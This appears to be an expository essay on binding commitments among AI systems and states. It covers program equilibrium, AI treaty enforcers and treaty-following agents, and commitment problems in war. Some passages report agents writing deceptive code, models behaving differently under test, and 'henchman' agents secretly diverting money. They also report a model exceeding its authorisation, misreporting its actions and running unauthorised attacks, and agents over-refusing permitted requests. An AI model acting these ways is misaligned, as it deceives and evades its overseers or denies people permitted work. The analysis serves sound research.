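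Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though it might seem that each would wait for the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which applies to proof systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true", then it can prove S itself.

1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If the statement had a proof, each program would find a proof that its opponent cooperates. Each would then cooperate, so the statement would be true.
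3. The system can prove step 2 just from the text of the two programs, without settling whether the statement has a proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof.
5. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

A parallel argument for mutual defection does not work, because the programs search only for proofs of cooperation and defect when they find none.

Barasz and colleagues showed that the two FairBots can cooperate when they are written in different programming languages and, within limits, when they use different systems of proof. A real program also has to stop searching for a proof at some point, and Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. Two states could then each write their own program, provided each program is simple enough for the other to prove things about it.

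FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed a second program, PrudentBot, to get the 5. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against an unconditional cooperator, which gets 0. If such programs became common, a party that promised to cooperate unconditionally would do badly.

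### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, went back to running the opponent's program and used chance to stop the endless loop. His program cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies what the opponent does.

When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a chance *e* of being the last, so the chain ends after 1/*e* levels on average, or ten if *e* is 0.1. The innermost program cooperates and each program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the program copies the opponent's simulated move instead.

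An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the program cooperates outright and 1 the rest of the time. Its average is 5*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 4*e*, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating if *e* is below one half. With *e* at 0.1, the defector gets 1.4, and the player using Oesterheld's program gets 0.9, slightly less than the 1 that player would get by always defecting.

Occasional cheating is harder to deter than constant defection. If *e* is 0.4, an opponent that always defects gets 2.6, but one that cooperates four times in five gets about 3.02. The program copies what the opponent did in the simulation, so it often cooperates when the opponent defects in the real game. Every such mixture is unprofitable only if *e* is at most one third.

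Oesterheld's program works without proofs and responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike. However, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that the method does not work for all games. With three players, for instance, each program might have to simulate both of the others. If *e* is 0.1, each simulation then starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the number can grow without limit.

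Oesterheld later showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that his program and a proof-based FairBot can cooperate in equilibrium. This is useful for a treaty because the parties don't have to agree on a single method. They still have to agree on what counts as cooperation, which is what parties argue about in most real negotiations.

### Fair and unfair outcomes

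Conditional commitments can sustain many outcomes besides equal cooperation, as Tennenholtz proved in a folk theorem. Every player has a floor, the lowest payoff the others can force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the floor is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least that. The players can all submit the same program, which carries out an agreed pattern of play and holds anyone who submits a different program to their floor. Any pattern that gives each player at least their floor is then an equilibrium.

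Suppose the agreed program has A always cooperate and B cooperate with probability 0.4. On average, A gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and B gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. A therefore does best by accepting 1.2. B's probability of cooperating can go as low as one third, which leaves A with 1 and B with about 4.33.

In Tennenholtz's theorem, the players randomise independently. For two-player games, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to outcomes that need a joint lottery. In one of their games, each player can fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If they randomise independently, the best they can do on equal terms is an average of 3.125 each. If a fair coin decides who gives way, each gets 5 on average.

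The commitments can include the coin flip. Each player secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, and their devices add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. As long as one player picks at random, the other can't influence the result. If a player submits a different agreement, the devices revert to fighting.

In their model, each player can also refuse to commit and play the original game. A can therefore accept an outcome of 1.2 against 4.2 voluntarily, in the sense that refusing would leave A worse off. It is still a bad deal for A compared with 3 each, and the theorem does not favour the equal split. Kalai and colleagues compare the choice among equilibria to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale happens only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They are fairly likely to do so if they talk beforehand. Which contract they sign depends on their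 bargaining positions, and each side has a reason to commit to its favourite before the other does.

An agreement that is fair to those who sign it can still harm outsiders. For example, many shops promise to match any competitor's price. A shop that cuts its price then gains no customers from rivals who automatically match it. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. The sellers then avoid the Prisoner's Dilemma of undercutting one another, and customers pay more.

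These theorems mostly assume that every player knows the others' payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends them to players with private information, such as a state that knows its own military strength better than its rival does. Each player can commit to revealing what it knows if the other side has made a suitable commitment. A folk theorem for this case gives conditions under which the players can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator.

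### Binding payments that miss the best outcome

If conditional commitments are hard to build, the parties might try paying each other to cooperate. In Jackson and Wilkie's model (*Endogenous games and mechanisms*, 2005), players first announce binding promises to pay each other depending on which actions they take, and then play the game.

With the payoffs used here, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. Suppose each player promises to pay 2 to the other for cooperating. Neither can now gain by defecting, and if both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each ends with 3.

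But A can do better by changing its promises. A promises to give back B's 2 whenever A cooperates, which cancels B's offer, and to pay B 1.10 for cooperating. A will now defect whatever B does. B then gets 1.10 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so B cooperates. A ends with 3.90 and B with 1.10, a total of 5 instead of 6. B could do the same to A.

Jackson and Wilkie proved that two players who don't randomise over their promises can sustain an outcome only if each gets at least what they could secure if only they could make promises. Here each could secure almost 4 that way, but the two can get only 6 in total, so mutual cooperation fails even though every promise is public, free to make and fully enforced. If defecting against a cooperator brought 4 instead of 5, each could secure only 3, and cooperation would survive. In some other games, promises of payment eliminate a good equilibrium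 that existed without them.

A third person who holds deposits can solve the problem. Suppose A promises that, if A defects, A will pay a large sum to B and the same sum to the third person. To cancel this penalty, B would have to pay A twice the sum and would get only half of that back. The solution fails if B and the third person conspire, since together they can return everything that A would lose.

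In this model, payments depend on actions but not on what the other side has promised, so A can rewrite its offer while B's stays the same. In a program equilibrium, B's program would read A's new text and defect. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a clause that forbids further contracts between the same parties, which would have a similar effect. A treaty between AI systems would also need such a clause, because a system free to make side payments could use them to change its rival's incentives under the treaty. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players reach outcomes that are efficient, in one sense of the term, in more cases when they make offers in turn than when they make them at once.

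### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, research on program equilibrium dealt mostly with programs that theorists had written by hand. Language models can write programs and read those written by others, so researchers can now run program equilibrium games as experiments.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well language models understand strategies written as code. They took 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. So that names wouldn't give the answer away, they removed the comments and masked the class names, and in a harder version they scrambled every name. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right in 88.0 percent of cases with masked names and 84.2 percent with scrambled ones.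 Models did worse on programs that make random choices. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Suppose A's program cooperates if a language model judges B's program to be cooperative, and the judgement is right with probability *a*. If B submits a program that cooperates, B gets 3*a* on average. If B submits one that defects, B gets 5(1 − *a*) + *a*. B does better by cooperating when *a* is above five sevenths, or about 71 percent, and the best scores in the test are well above that. A's program also acts on the judgement automatically, whereas the follower in Bagwell's game dismisses a bad report as a mistake. However, nobody had designed the 239 programs to fool a language model. A cheat would search for code that only looks cooperative, and the model's accuracy on such code could be much lower.

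Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had an open-weight model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, both agents submitted a Python program that could read the opponent's program and played ten rounds of the game. The agents then saw the results and the opponent's code, and could rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game where players collect coins on a grid and taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player.

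The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that often wrote code meant to mislead. But they did not do much better than the agents they faced. Agents of every kind generally earned most against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation.

The researchers also calculated which kinds of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

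The experiment is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it may seem. Each stage lasted ten rounds, and players in repeated games can cooperate without reading any code, by reacting to each other's previous moves. The agents seem to have learned to do this. Their programs analysed the opponent's code much less after the first stage, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. The agents could also replace their programs after every stage, so a program committed its author for ten rounds at most. A single round with high stakes, such as a surprise attack, would be a harder test.

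Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list further limits: there were only two players, each saw the other's code perfectly, and no one tried to formally prove anything about the code. They also mention an earlier experiment in which transparent agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) develops the same basic idea, using a language model as an approximate interpreter of another agent's policy. Its method improves the policies step by step through written feedback, whereas Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner relied on prompting.

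### How far a neural network is from a readable program

A program that compares two texts can be written in one line, and anyone who knows the programming language can see what it will do. Nobody can read the weights of a trained neural network that way, and each method of making commitments conditional runs into a different difficulty when it depends on reading a network.

The exact-copy method is the easiest to transfer. If both states use the same model, they can compare fingerprints of the weights and the instructions. But the fingerprints would no longer match if either side trained its model further, and rival states are unlikely to trust their defence to the same model, since any weakness would then affect both.

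Proof is the hardest approach to apply. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A FairBot facing such an opponent would find no proof of cooperation, so it would defect even if the opponent was going to cooperate.

Simulation is more practical because it requires only running the network, not understanding it. But a state would have to give its rival access to the weights or agree on a secure place to run both models. Oesterheld also assumes that the opponent's program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so the program can't behave well in one and badly in the other. A model that commands drones receives sensor readings, messages and dates, and a simulation would have to fake all of these convincingly. Otherwise the model could recognise the simulation, as models often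 recognise tests, and cooperate only there.

Alternatively, the network can write a short program that acts in its place, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. As with the drones' shutdown rule, this works only for simple rules, such as "stay 50 kilometres from the border if the other side's program has the same rule". The commitment also lasts only as long as the network can't replace the program.

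## AI systems that carry out and enforce agreements

A short program can keep drones 50 kilometres from a border, but most treaties also need someone to interpret their wording and carry out the duties they impose. Suppose two neighbouring states, North and South, agree that neither will keep more than 1,000 military drones. Two years later, North's government orders 200 more. The two states could have given AI one or more of four jobs.

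| Design | What happens when North orders the drones | Who must trust whom | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that binds its builder | North's own system blocks the order or damages North's forces | South trusts a system that North built, and North trusts it not to act by mistake | North leaves itself a secret exception or an off switch |
| A jointly built enforcer | The enforcer warns North, then destroys the extra drones | Both states trust the enforcer and the people who maintain it | One state or an insider takes over its weights, updates or supplies |
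| Treaty-following agents | The agents that buy parts and run factories refuse the order | South trusts that North runs the agreed agents and gives such work to nobody else | North retrains the agents or feeds them false information |
| An AI arbitrator | South complains, the arbitrator rules against North, and someone else has to act on the ruling | Both states trust the arbitrator and whoever enforces its rulings | One side influences the choice of model, its training or the evidence |

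### An AI that binds its own builder

An essay from the research organisation Forethought, *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), asks how the United States and China could enforce a deal to share power when no authority stands above them. It suggests that each state could install an enforcing AI that acts against the state itself. If the state broke the deal, the system would do enough damage to its own side to make the breach unprofitable. (The essay also considers systems that retaliate against the other side.)

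This works like B's deposit in the trust game, but no third party has to hold the money. If the 200 drones are worth 50 to North, the system has to destroy something North values at more than 50. It also has to act automatically, because North's government would never order the damage once it had the drones. A milder version could lock the factory's machines after the thousandth drone.

North built the system, so its engineers know the code better than any inspector and could hide an exception in it. According to the essay, South may struggle to verify what the system really does. For North, the risk is that a miscount could trigger the damage when nobody has broken the treaty. A larger penalty deters more but makes such mistakes more harmful, so North will want one that is only just large enough to deter violations.

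### An enforcer with force of its own

The two states could instead build the enforcer together, rather than rely on a third party's, as with MacAskill and Moorhouse's "treaty bots." *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes an impartial military that the United States and China create and put under AI control. The essay argues that a world police force has never been feasible because any enforcer strong enough to be credible is also the most valuable thing to capture. According to the essay, AI could reduce the risk of capture because the two sides would design the system's motivations together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

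Calling a jointly built AI system "easy to verify" is optimistic, because nobody has a reliable way to read a model's aims. Building the system together gives both sides access to the weights and training data, which a rival's auditors would rarely get, but this access doesn't help if neither side would recognise a bad aim there.

The enforcer's size also matters. If drones are a crude measure of military strength and North and South have 1,000 each, an enforcer with 1,500 could restrain either state alone, but the two could still abolish it if both wanted to. An enforcer with 2,500 could resist even their joint decision. However, any enforcer strong enough to restrain one state is also strong enough to decide a war between them. If North captured the smaller enforcer, it would have 2,500 drones against South's 1,000, whereas without any treaty the two might have been about equal.

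North could capture the enforcer without attacking its headquarters. The system needs electricity, spare parts and software updates, and whoever supplies them could withhold them or tamper with them. The system would be safer from the states if it made its own supplies, but the states would then have no way to stop it if it malfunctioned.

The essay also considers merging functions so that each side depends on the other, as European states did with trade policy and, in some cases, their currencies. It cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib that major powers develop frontier AI jointly. In the drone example, North could make all the motors and South all the guidance systems. North then couldn't build 200 extra drones without South noticing, and nobody would need a robot army. The arrangement would last until North learned to make guidance systems. The essay is more hopeful than not that some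 mix of these methods could hold a great-power deal together, but it warns that leaders may find them too strange and untested to rely on.

### Why loyal agents can make promises less believable

AI systems could also affect a treaty just by doing a state's everyday work, even if they have no special role in enforcing it. A state or company can act only through agents, which until now have been people. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe has argued that AI agents that are loyal to their principal (the person or body they work for) but ignore the law would make it harder to believe the principal's promises about how it will act after AGI.

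In his example, two AI companies consider splitting the profits from AGI so that neither has to rush its safety work. Each fears that the other's AI agent will aim only to enrich that company's shareholders. Such an agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends it to the shareholders without passing it through the company, so the partner couldn't claim its share. The agent might also corrupt any court case that followed. Each company can foresee this, so they probably won't sign.

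*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies the argument to states and calls such agents "henchmen". North's government might intend to respect the cap. But if it tells an agent to make the country as secure as possible, the agent might buy parts for extra drones through a shell company without any official asking for them. South can't tell whether the government ordered the purchase, so it may assume that it did.

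Human officials break rules too, but some refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and many fear prosecution or foreign sanctions. The article points out that a loyal but lawless AI would have few such reasons to hold back and might be better at hiding what it did. It also cites experiments in which machines carried out requests to cheat much more often than people did. Such agents would weaken treaties but not make them impossible, because states would still have reasons to honour them, such as their reputation and the risk that the other side would stop complying.

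### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

O'Keefe and others proposed law-following AI as a remedy. These agents would work loyally for their principals but refuse to break a broad set of laws. *Treaty-Following AI* adapts the idea to states. A treaty-following agent obeys its state except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty, which the article calls an "AI-guiding treaty". One way to build such an agent would be to have it reason in writing before it acts. North's procurement agent might handle the order like this:

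1. It checks whether the order could breach the treaty and finds the cap of 1,000.
2. It considers what the cap could mean and how it applies, for instance whether North has retired enough old drones to make room.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults the rulings of the treaty's tribunal or other international law, and ranks the possible readings.
4. It estimates how likely the order is to be a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk that the states have agreed to accept.
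5. If the risk is too high, it refuses. It may suggest something lawful, such as replacing 200 old drones.

A full legal analysis before every action would take too much computing. The article suggests that agents could rely on quick judgement in routine cases, as law-abiding people do, or look up how other agents decided similar cases.

The article treats the treaty's text as a technical limit on what the agent may do, much as AI companies already train models to follow a written list of principles. The agent needs no moral respect for the treaty, but fear of sanctions would not be enough. If the agent complied only because sanctions would hurt North, it would break the treaty as soon as the extra drones seemed to outweigh that harm.

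A refusal doesn't stop North from giving the same order to army officers, another ministry's agents or a private company. The treaty therefore has to define which agents it covers. It could cover government agents in certain fields, all government agents, or every agent on the state's territory, in which case North would have to pass laws for private firms. Wider coverage closes loopholes but leaves South with far more to inspect. Refusals would matter more as states automated more of their work, because a government whose factories and supply offices run on AI can't easily build 200 drones without it.

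North could also split the order among several agents, with one buying motors, another buying cameras and a third assembling them. The article warns that each agent might conclude that its own task is lawful, even if all of them can see that the overall result is not.

Since AI agents can read very long documents, the treaty could be much more detailed than usual. It could set separate rules for individual bases, give the two states different duties, or include rules that take effect only once somebody invents a certain technology. North and South could also test the draft for loopholes and close them before signing. According to the article, though, long texts are harder to negotiate and may contain more ambiguities and contradictions.

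### Who is responsible for the agent

International law treats a human officer's official acts as acts of the state even when he exceeds his orders. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, set out the main rules on this in 2001 with human beings in mind, and it is less clear whether they cover AI agents. If they don't, North could blame the 200 drones on a faulty agent, and South might have no legal claim. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that a sophisticated agent could exploit the same gap by reasoning that the treaty binds states and their officials, that an AI agent is neither, and that it is therefore free to build the drones.

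The article weighs several solutions. A new treaty on AI liability would take too long. Making the agents legal persons under international law would separate them from the state that deploys them. This would weaken that state's responsibility, although the aim is to bind the state. A state could make its agents legal persons under its own law, but this would be politically contested and isn't necessary.

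The article's preferred approach is to treat the agents as part of the state's own conduct, and it cites several grounds in the existing rules. The agents depend completely on the state for computing power, they act on its instructions and under its control, and the state can formally adopt their conduct as its own. However, the Commission's commentary requires some act or omission by a human being. The article argues that this requirement is met because somebody always deploys and instructs the agent. The two states could avoid the dispute by writing into the treaty that each is responsible for everything its AI agents do.

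### Reading a treaty under the Vienna Convention

Suppose North already has 1,000 military drones and orders 200 cargo drones that mechanics could arm within an hour. To decide whether the cargo drones count as military drones, an agent could apply the general rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Most of these rules also bind states that never joined the Convention, because they reflect customary law.

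- Ordinary meaning: Article 31 requires a reading in good faith that follows the ordinary meaning of the words. An unarmed cargo drone is not a "military drone" in ordinary speech, which favours North.
- Object and purpose: the same article requires the agent to read the words in the light of what the treaty is for. If the preamble gives the aim as preventing surprise attacks, a drone that is ready for war in an hour probably counts.
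- Context: the annexes and related agreements also matter. One of them might list the models that the states had in mind.
- Later agreement and practice: if both states have left cargo drones out of their counts for years, that favours North again.
- Other law: the agent also considers any relevant rules of international law that apply between the two states.
- Negotiating records: Article 32 allows the agent to consult these if the meaning is still unclear or the result would be absurd.

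The Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so *Treaty-Following AI* argues that no rule prevents an AI from doing so. The agent's interpretation would govern only the agent's own conduct and would not bind South or a court.

The rules are open to interpretation, and the article distinguishes the "best" reading, which a neutral judge would reach, from a merely "defensible" one, which a government's lawyer might argue for. According to the article, states probably would not deploy agents that gave no weight to their interests. North's agents might then approve the cargo drones while South's agents regard them as a breach. If South's agents also read the rules in their own state's favour, both states end up with 1,200 drones, and each can claim to comply. O'Keefe suggested resolving every ambiguity in favour of tighter limits on the agents. That would remove the temptation to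 stretch the rules, but North's agents would then refuse some orders that the treaty allows.

A state could also tamper with the sources. Since later practice counts, North could flood the internet with false reports that South has always ignored cargo drones. The article cites a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In tests the article also cites, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. North and South could reduce this risk by limiting their agents to authenticated records.

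Language models can already produce respectable legal work. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in a leading student competition in international law. The briefs earned average to superior scores, though judges found their substantive analysis weak. The article also reports that models tested by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis could describe the correct method for identifying customary law but had not used it. South therefore can't rely on the written reasoning of North's agents to learn how they reached a decision. The article suggests that the two states instead test the agents until both accept the results, much as people judge a court by the consistency of its rulings. As with any behavioural test, though, the agents may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

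### AI arbitrators and the gaps in a contract

An AI arbitrator decides what an agreement requires, but others must carry out the decision. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes one for private deals. Two people could bet on a difficult question, such as whether moral claims can be objectively true. They would choose a future model from a developer they both roughly trust, and agree on the question's wording, the date and the fairness tests the model must pass. The model would then decide who has won or cancel the bet. A court or an escrow service (a third party that holds the stakes) could enforce payment, although an escrow service can't hold wealth the parties have yet to earn.

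No court has authority over North and South, so North might ignore the ruling. The arbitrator would still settle whether North had broken the treaty, which would make it easier for other states to agree on sanctions. The arbitrator could also instruct an enforcer or agents that follow the treaty.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what the parties must do in every situation. Practically all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing it all down would take too long. Suppose an agreement limits North to 1,000 drones, and an engineer then invents a drone that splits into ten smaller ones in flight. If North built 1,000 of these, it would have either 1,000 drones or 10,000, depending on how one counts. A simple program would apply whatever counting rule its programmers had written. An AI that understands ordinary language could interpret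 the cap in light of its purpose and conclude that each of the ten counts.

A human judge can also complete an incomplete contract in this sense, but an AI can decide more quickly, more cheaply and, if necessary, in secret. The parties can therefore submit thousands of small questions that would never reach a court. If they have access to the same model, they can also check how it would rule before they act. This prevents some honest mistakes, but it also lets North try a hundred descriptions of its new drone until it finds one that gets a favorable ruling.

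Whoever chooses or trains the arbitrator gains power over the terms. In the splitting-drone case, the treaty doesn't specify whether North may have 1,000 machines or ten times as many, so one ruling decides. A developer could bias such rulings through the training data or a hidden instruction, without changing the treaty. An honest developer could also bias them by accident. Even a slight bias matters if the arbitrator decides thousands of cases, and South might mistake it for bad luck. Freezing the model on the day of signing would prevent later tampering, but the model would keep any bias it already had and might misunderstand technologies that appeared afterwards.

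*Treaty-Following AI* proposes giving the final say to human arbitrators whom the states appoint. The arbitrators could rule on real disputes, and on hypothetical cases before such disputes arise, and the AI agents could follow those decisions. This would make it harder for a developer to control the terms, but it would give some of that power to the arbitrators. If their rulings drifted too far from what the states wanted, the states might leave the treaty.

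### How well present agents stay within limits

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

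The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, and Jain said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits. Agents that follow a treaty would need the same balance, because a state wants them to find a way around a missing part or an uncooperative supplier, but they must not look for ways around the treaty.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, it continued even after the testers told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the limits but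 took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The Institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and cautioned that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation.

Overseers may also react too slowly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A response at that speed might be soon enough to cancel an AI system's order for drones, but not to stop a drone attack it had launched.

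In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested whether agents obey rules that conflict with their task. They had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant, a job much like that of North's procurement agent. The assistant was supposed to save money, but a regulation in its instructions required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Across all conditions, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent.

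When the rule was strictly worded and didn't mention penalties, ten of the twelve models always complied. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine would be 2,400 dollars, the same amount saved by using the cheapest supplier. Five models still complied every time, but the compliance rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 percent. Some models apparently treated the fine as a price. A treaty that describes its sanctions in detail could therefore make some agents less likely to obey it. Pressure from managers also led to many violations. But in 96 percent of violations, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning, so an inspector with access to the logs could have found most of them.

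Agents comply with a rule more often when they are given its full text. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six agents to copy pages from 1,626 popular websites that prohibit automated copying. Given only a plain request, five of the six almost never complied with the prohibition. When the researchers pasted in the website's terms, three agents complied more than 70 percent of the time. When they also added a strong legal warning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied 85.9 percent of the time, the highest rate of any agent in that condition.

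When the request included an instruction to ignore the terms, Claude refused 99.7 percent of the time. But it also refused 98.5 percent of such requests for websites that had no such prohibition, so it was probably reacting to the request's wording without checking the rules. An agent that refused every order mentioning drones would satisfy South, but no government would use it. In the same study, 180 human participants complied about as often as the agents and refused permitted requests much more often, so replacing agents with people would not necessarily help.

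*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that telling agents to respect copyright greatly reduced violations, but people given the same instruction still did better than any model. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) found that giving agents the text of European Union regulations improved their compliance but did not guarantee it.

None of these models was trained specifically to follow a particular treaty, and newer models have replaced several of them. The results therefore show how general-purpose agents behave by default. Developers who prioritized treaty compliance could probably do much better, and they would need to, because North's minister can keep rewording a forbidden order. If an agent refuses the order 86 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the minister has about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

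### Where the need for trust goes

In all four designs, South still has to trust the developers who trained the model and the people who maintain it, instead of North's government. It also has to trust that the system is aligned, which nobody can yet confirm. If a company in North trained both states' agents, South may be no better off than if it had trusted North's government.

Joint design and inspection can narrow the problem. Engineers from both states could train the model together, so that North could add a secret exception only if South's engineers missed it. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests publishing the agents' standing instructions, checking that nobody has altered the approved weights, and having the agents connect regularly to a certified server, which could compare a random sample of their legal decisions with those of an independent AI. Some companies already give foreign governments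 similar access by letting them examine source code in secure facilities. South would then rely on a system it helped build and can keep checking, instead of on the good faith of every future government in North.

Joint design mainly protects each state against cheating by the other. It protects them much less against a flaw that neither side notices, because a misaligned model could deceive both teams of engineers. The damage would depend on what the states had allowed the AI to do. If a treaty-following agent fails to refuse, North gets the drones its government wanted. South is then roughly where it would have been without the agent, though perhaps less prepared. If an arbitrator makes an absurd ruling, both states can ignore it. But a misaligned enforcer with 1,500 drones could attack either state. States could therefore sensibly use treaty-following agents long before AI was reliable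 enough to command an armed enforcer.

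## What parties could gain

Devices that make agreements binding are hard to build and risky to rely on, so they are worth having only if the gains are large. The largest gains would probably come from preventing wars.

### Wars that a binding promise could prevent

War is costly for both sides, so if two states know roughly how a war would end, both would do better to settle on similar terms without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to do this. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get better terms. They may also face a commitment problem, meaning that they cannot credibly promise to keep to a settlement.

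Suppose states A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes everything in both years, and A would win with probability 0.8. Fighting reduces each side's total by 10. On average, A would end up with 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 and B with 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30.

But B is growing, and A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 by next year. B could then expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war over that year's 100, so it won't settle for less, and A will get at most 30. Even if B gives A all of this year's 100, A gets at most 130 by waiting. A therefore attacks now. A binding agreement to split each year's 100 in the ratio 80 to 20 would have given A 160 and B 40, 10 more each than they expect from war.

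B's promise only has to cover part of the 200. If A takes all of this year's 100, it needs 50 next year to do as well as it would by fighting. Without a binding promise, B would be strong enough by then to leave A only 30, so B has to commit to giving A 20 more.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. The states fight if the amount the rising side could secure by force grows by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by avoiding war. In the example, B's fallback rises by 40, from 30 to 70, while peace saves only 20. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, B's fallback would rise by 20 and A would no longer gain by attacking.

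B could therefore also avoid the war by limiting its own growth. If it held A's chance at 0.4 and let A have everything this year, B would still get 50, compared with 30 from war. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes did something similar when they took new territory, by allowing their rivals compensating gains. A verifiable cap on weapons or computing power could serve the same purpose.

Bargaining itself can also shift power. A state that talks instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to strike first. A state that gives up a mountain pass is less able to resist the next demand. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit himself not to do so may have contributed to a war that neither side wanted.

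In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. German leaders in 1914 worried that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, though it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

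*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a race for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it, mostly because of commitment problems. If such a system could multiply a state's power within months, the shift in power might be far larger than what the two sides could save by avoiding war.

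### Sharing power before anyone has won

Two states can also gain from a binding agreement when neither knows which of them will become stronger. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner can take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1.

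The essay assumes that both sides have logarithmic utility, meaning that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. Going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 10,000 units count as 4, 100 units as 2 and 1 unit as 0. An even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit averages 2, so each side would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the gamble, and an even split would give each side 5,000.

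At even odds, both sides would prefer any split between 1/99 and 99/1 to the gamble. As the odds become less even, the stronger side demands more.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least the stronger side accepts | Least the weaker side accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
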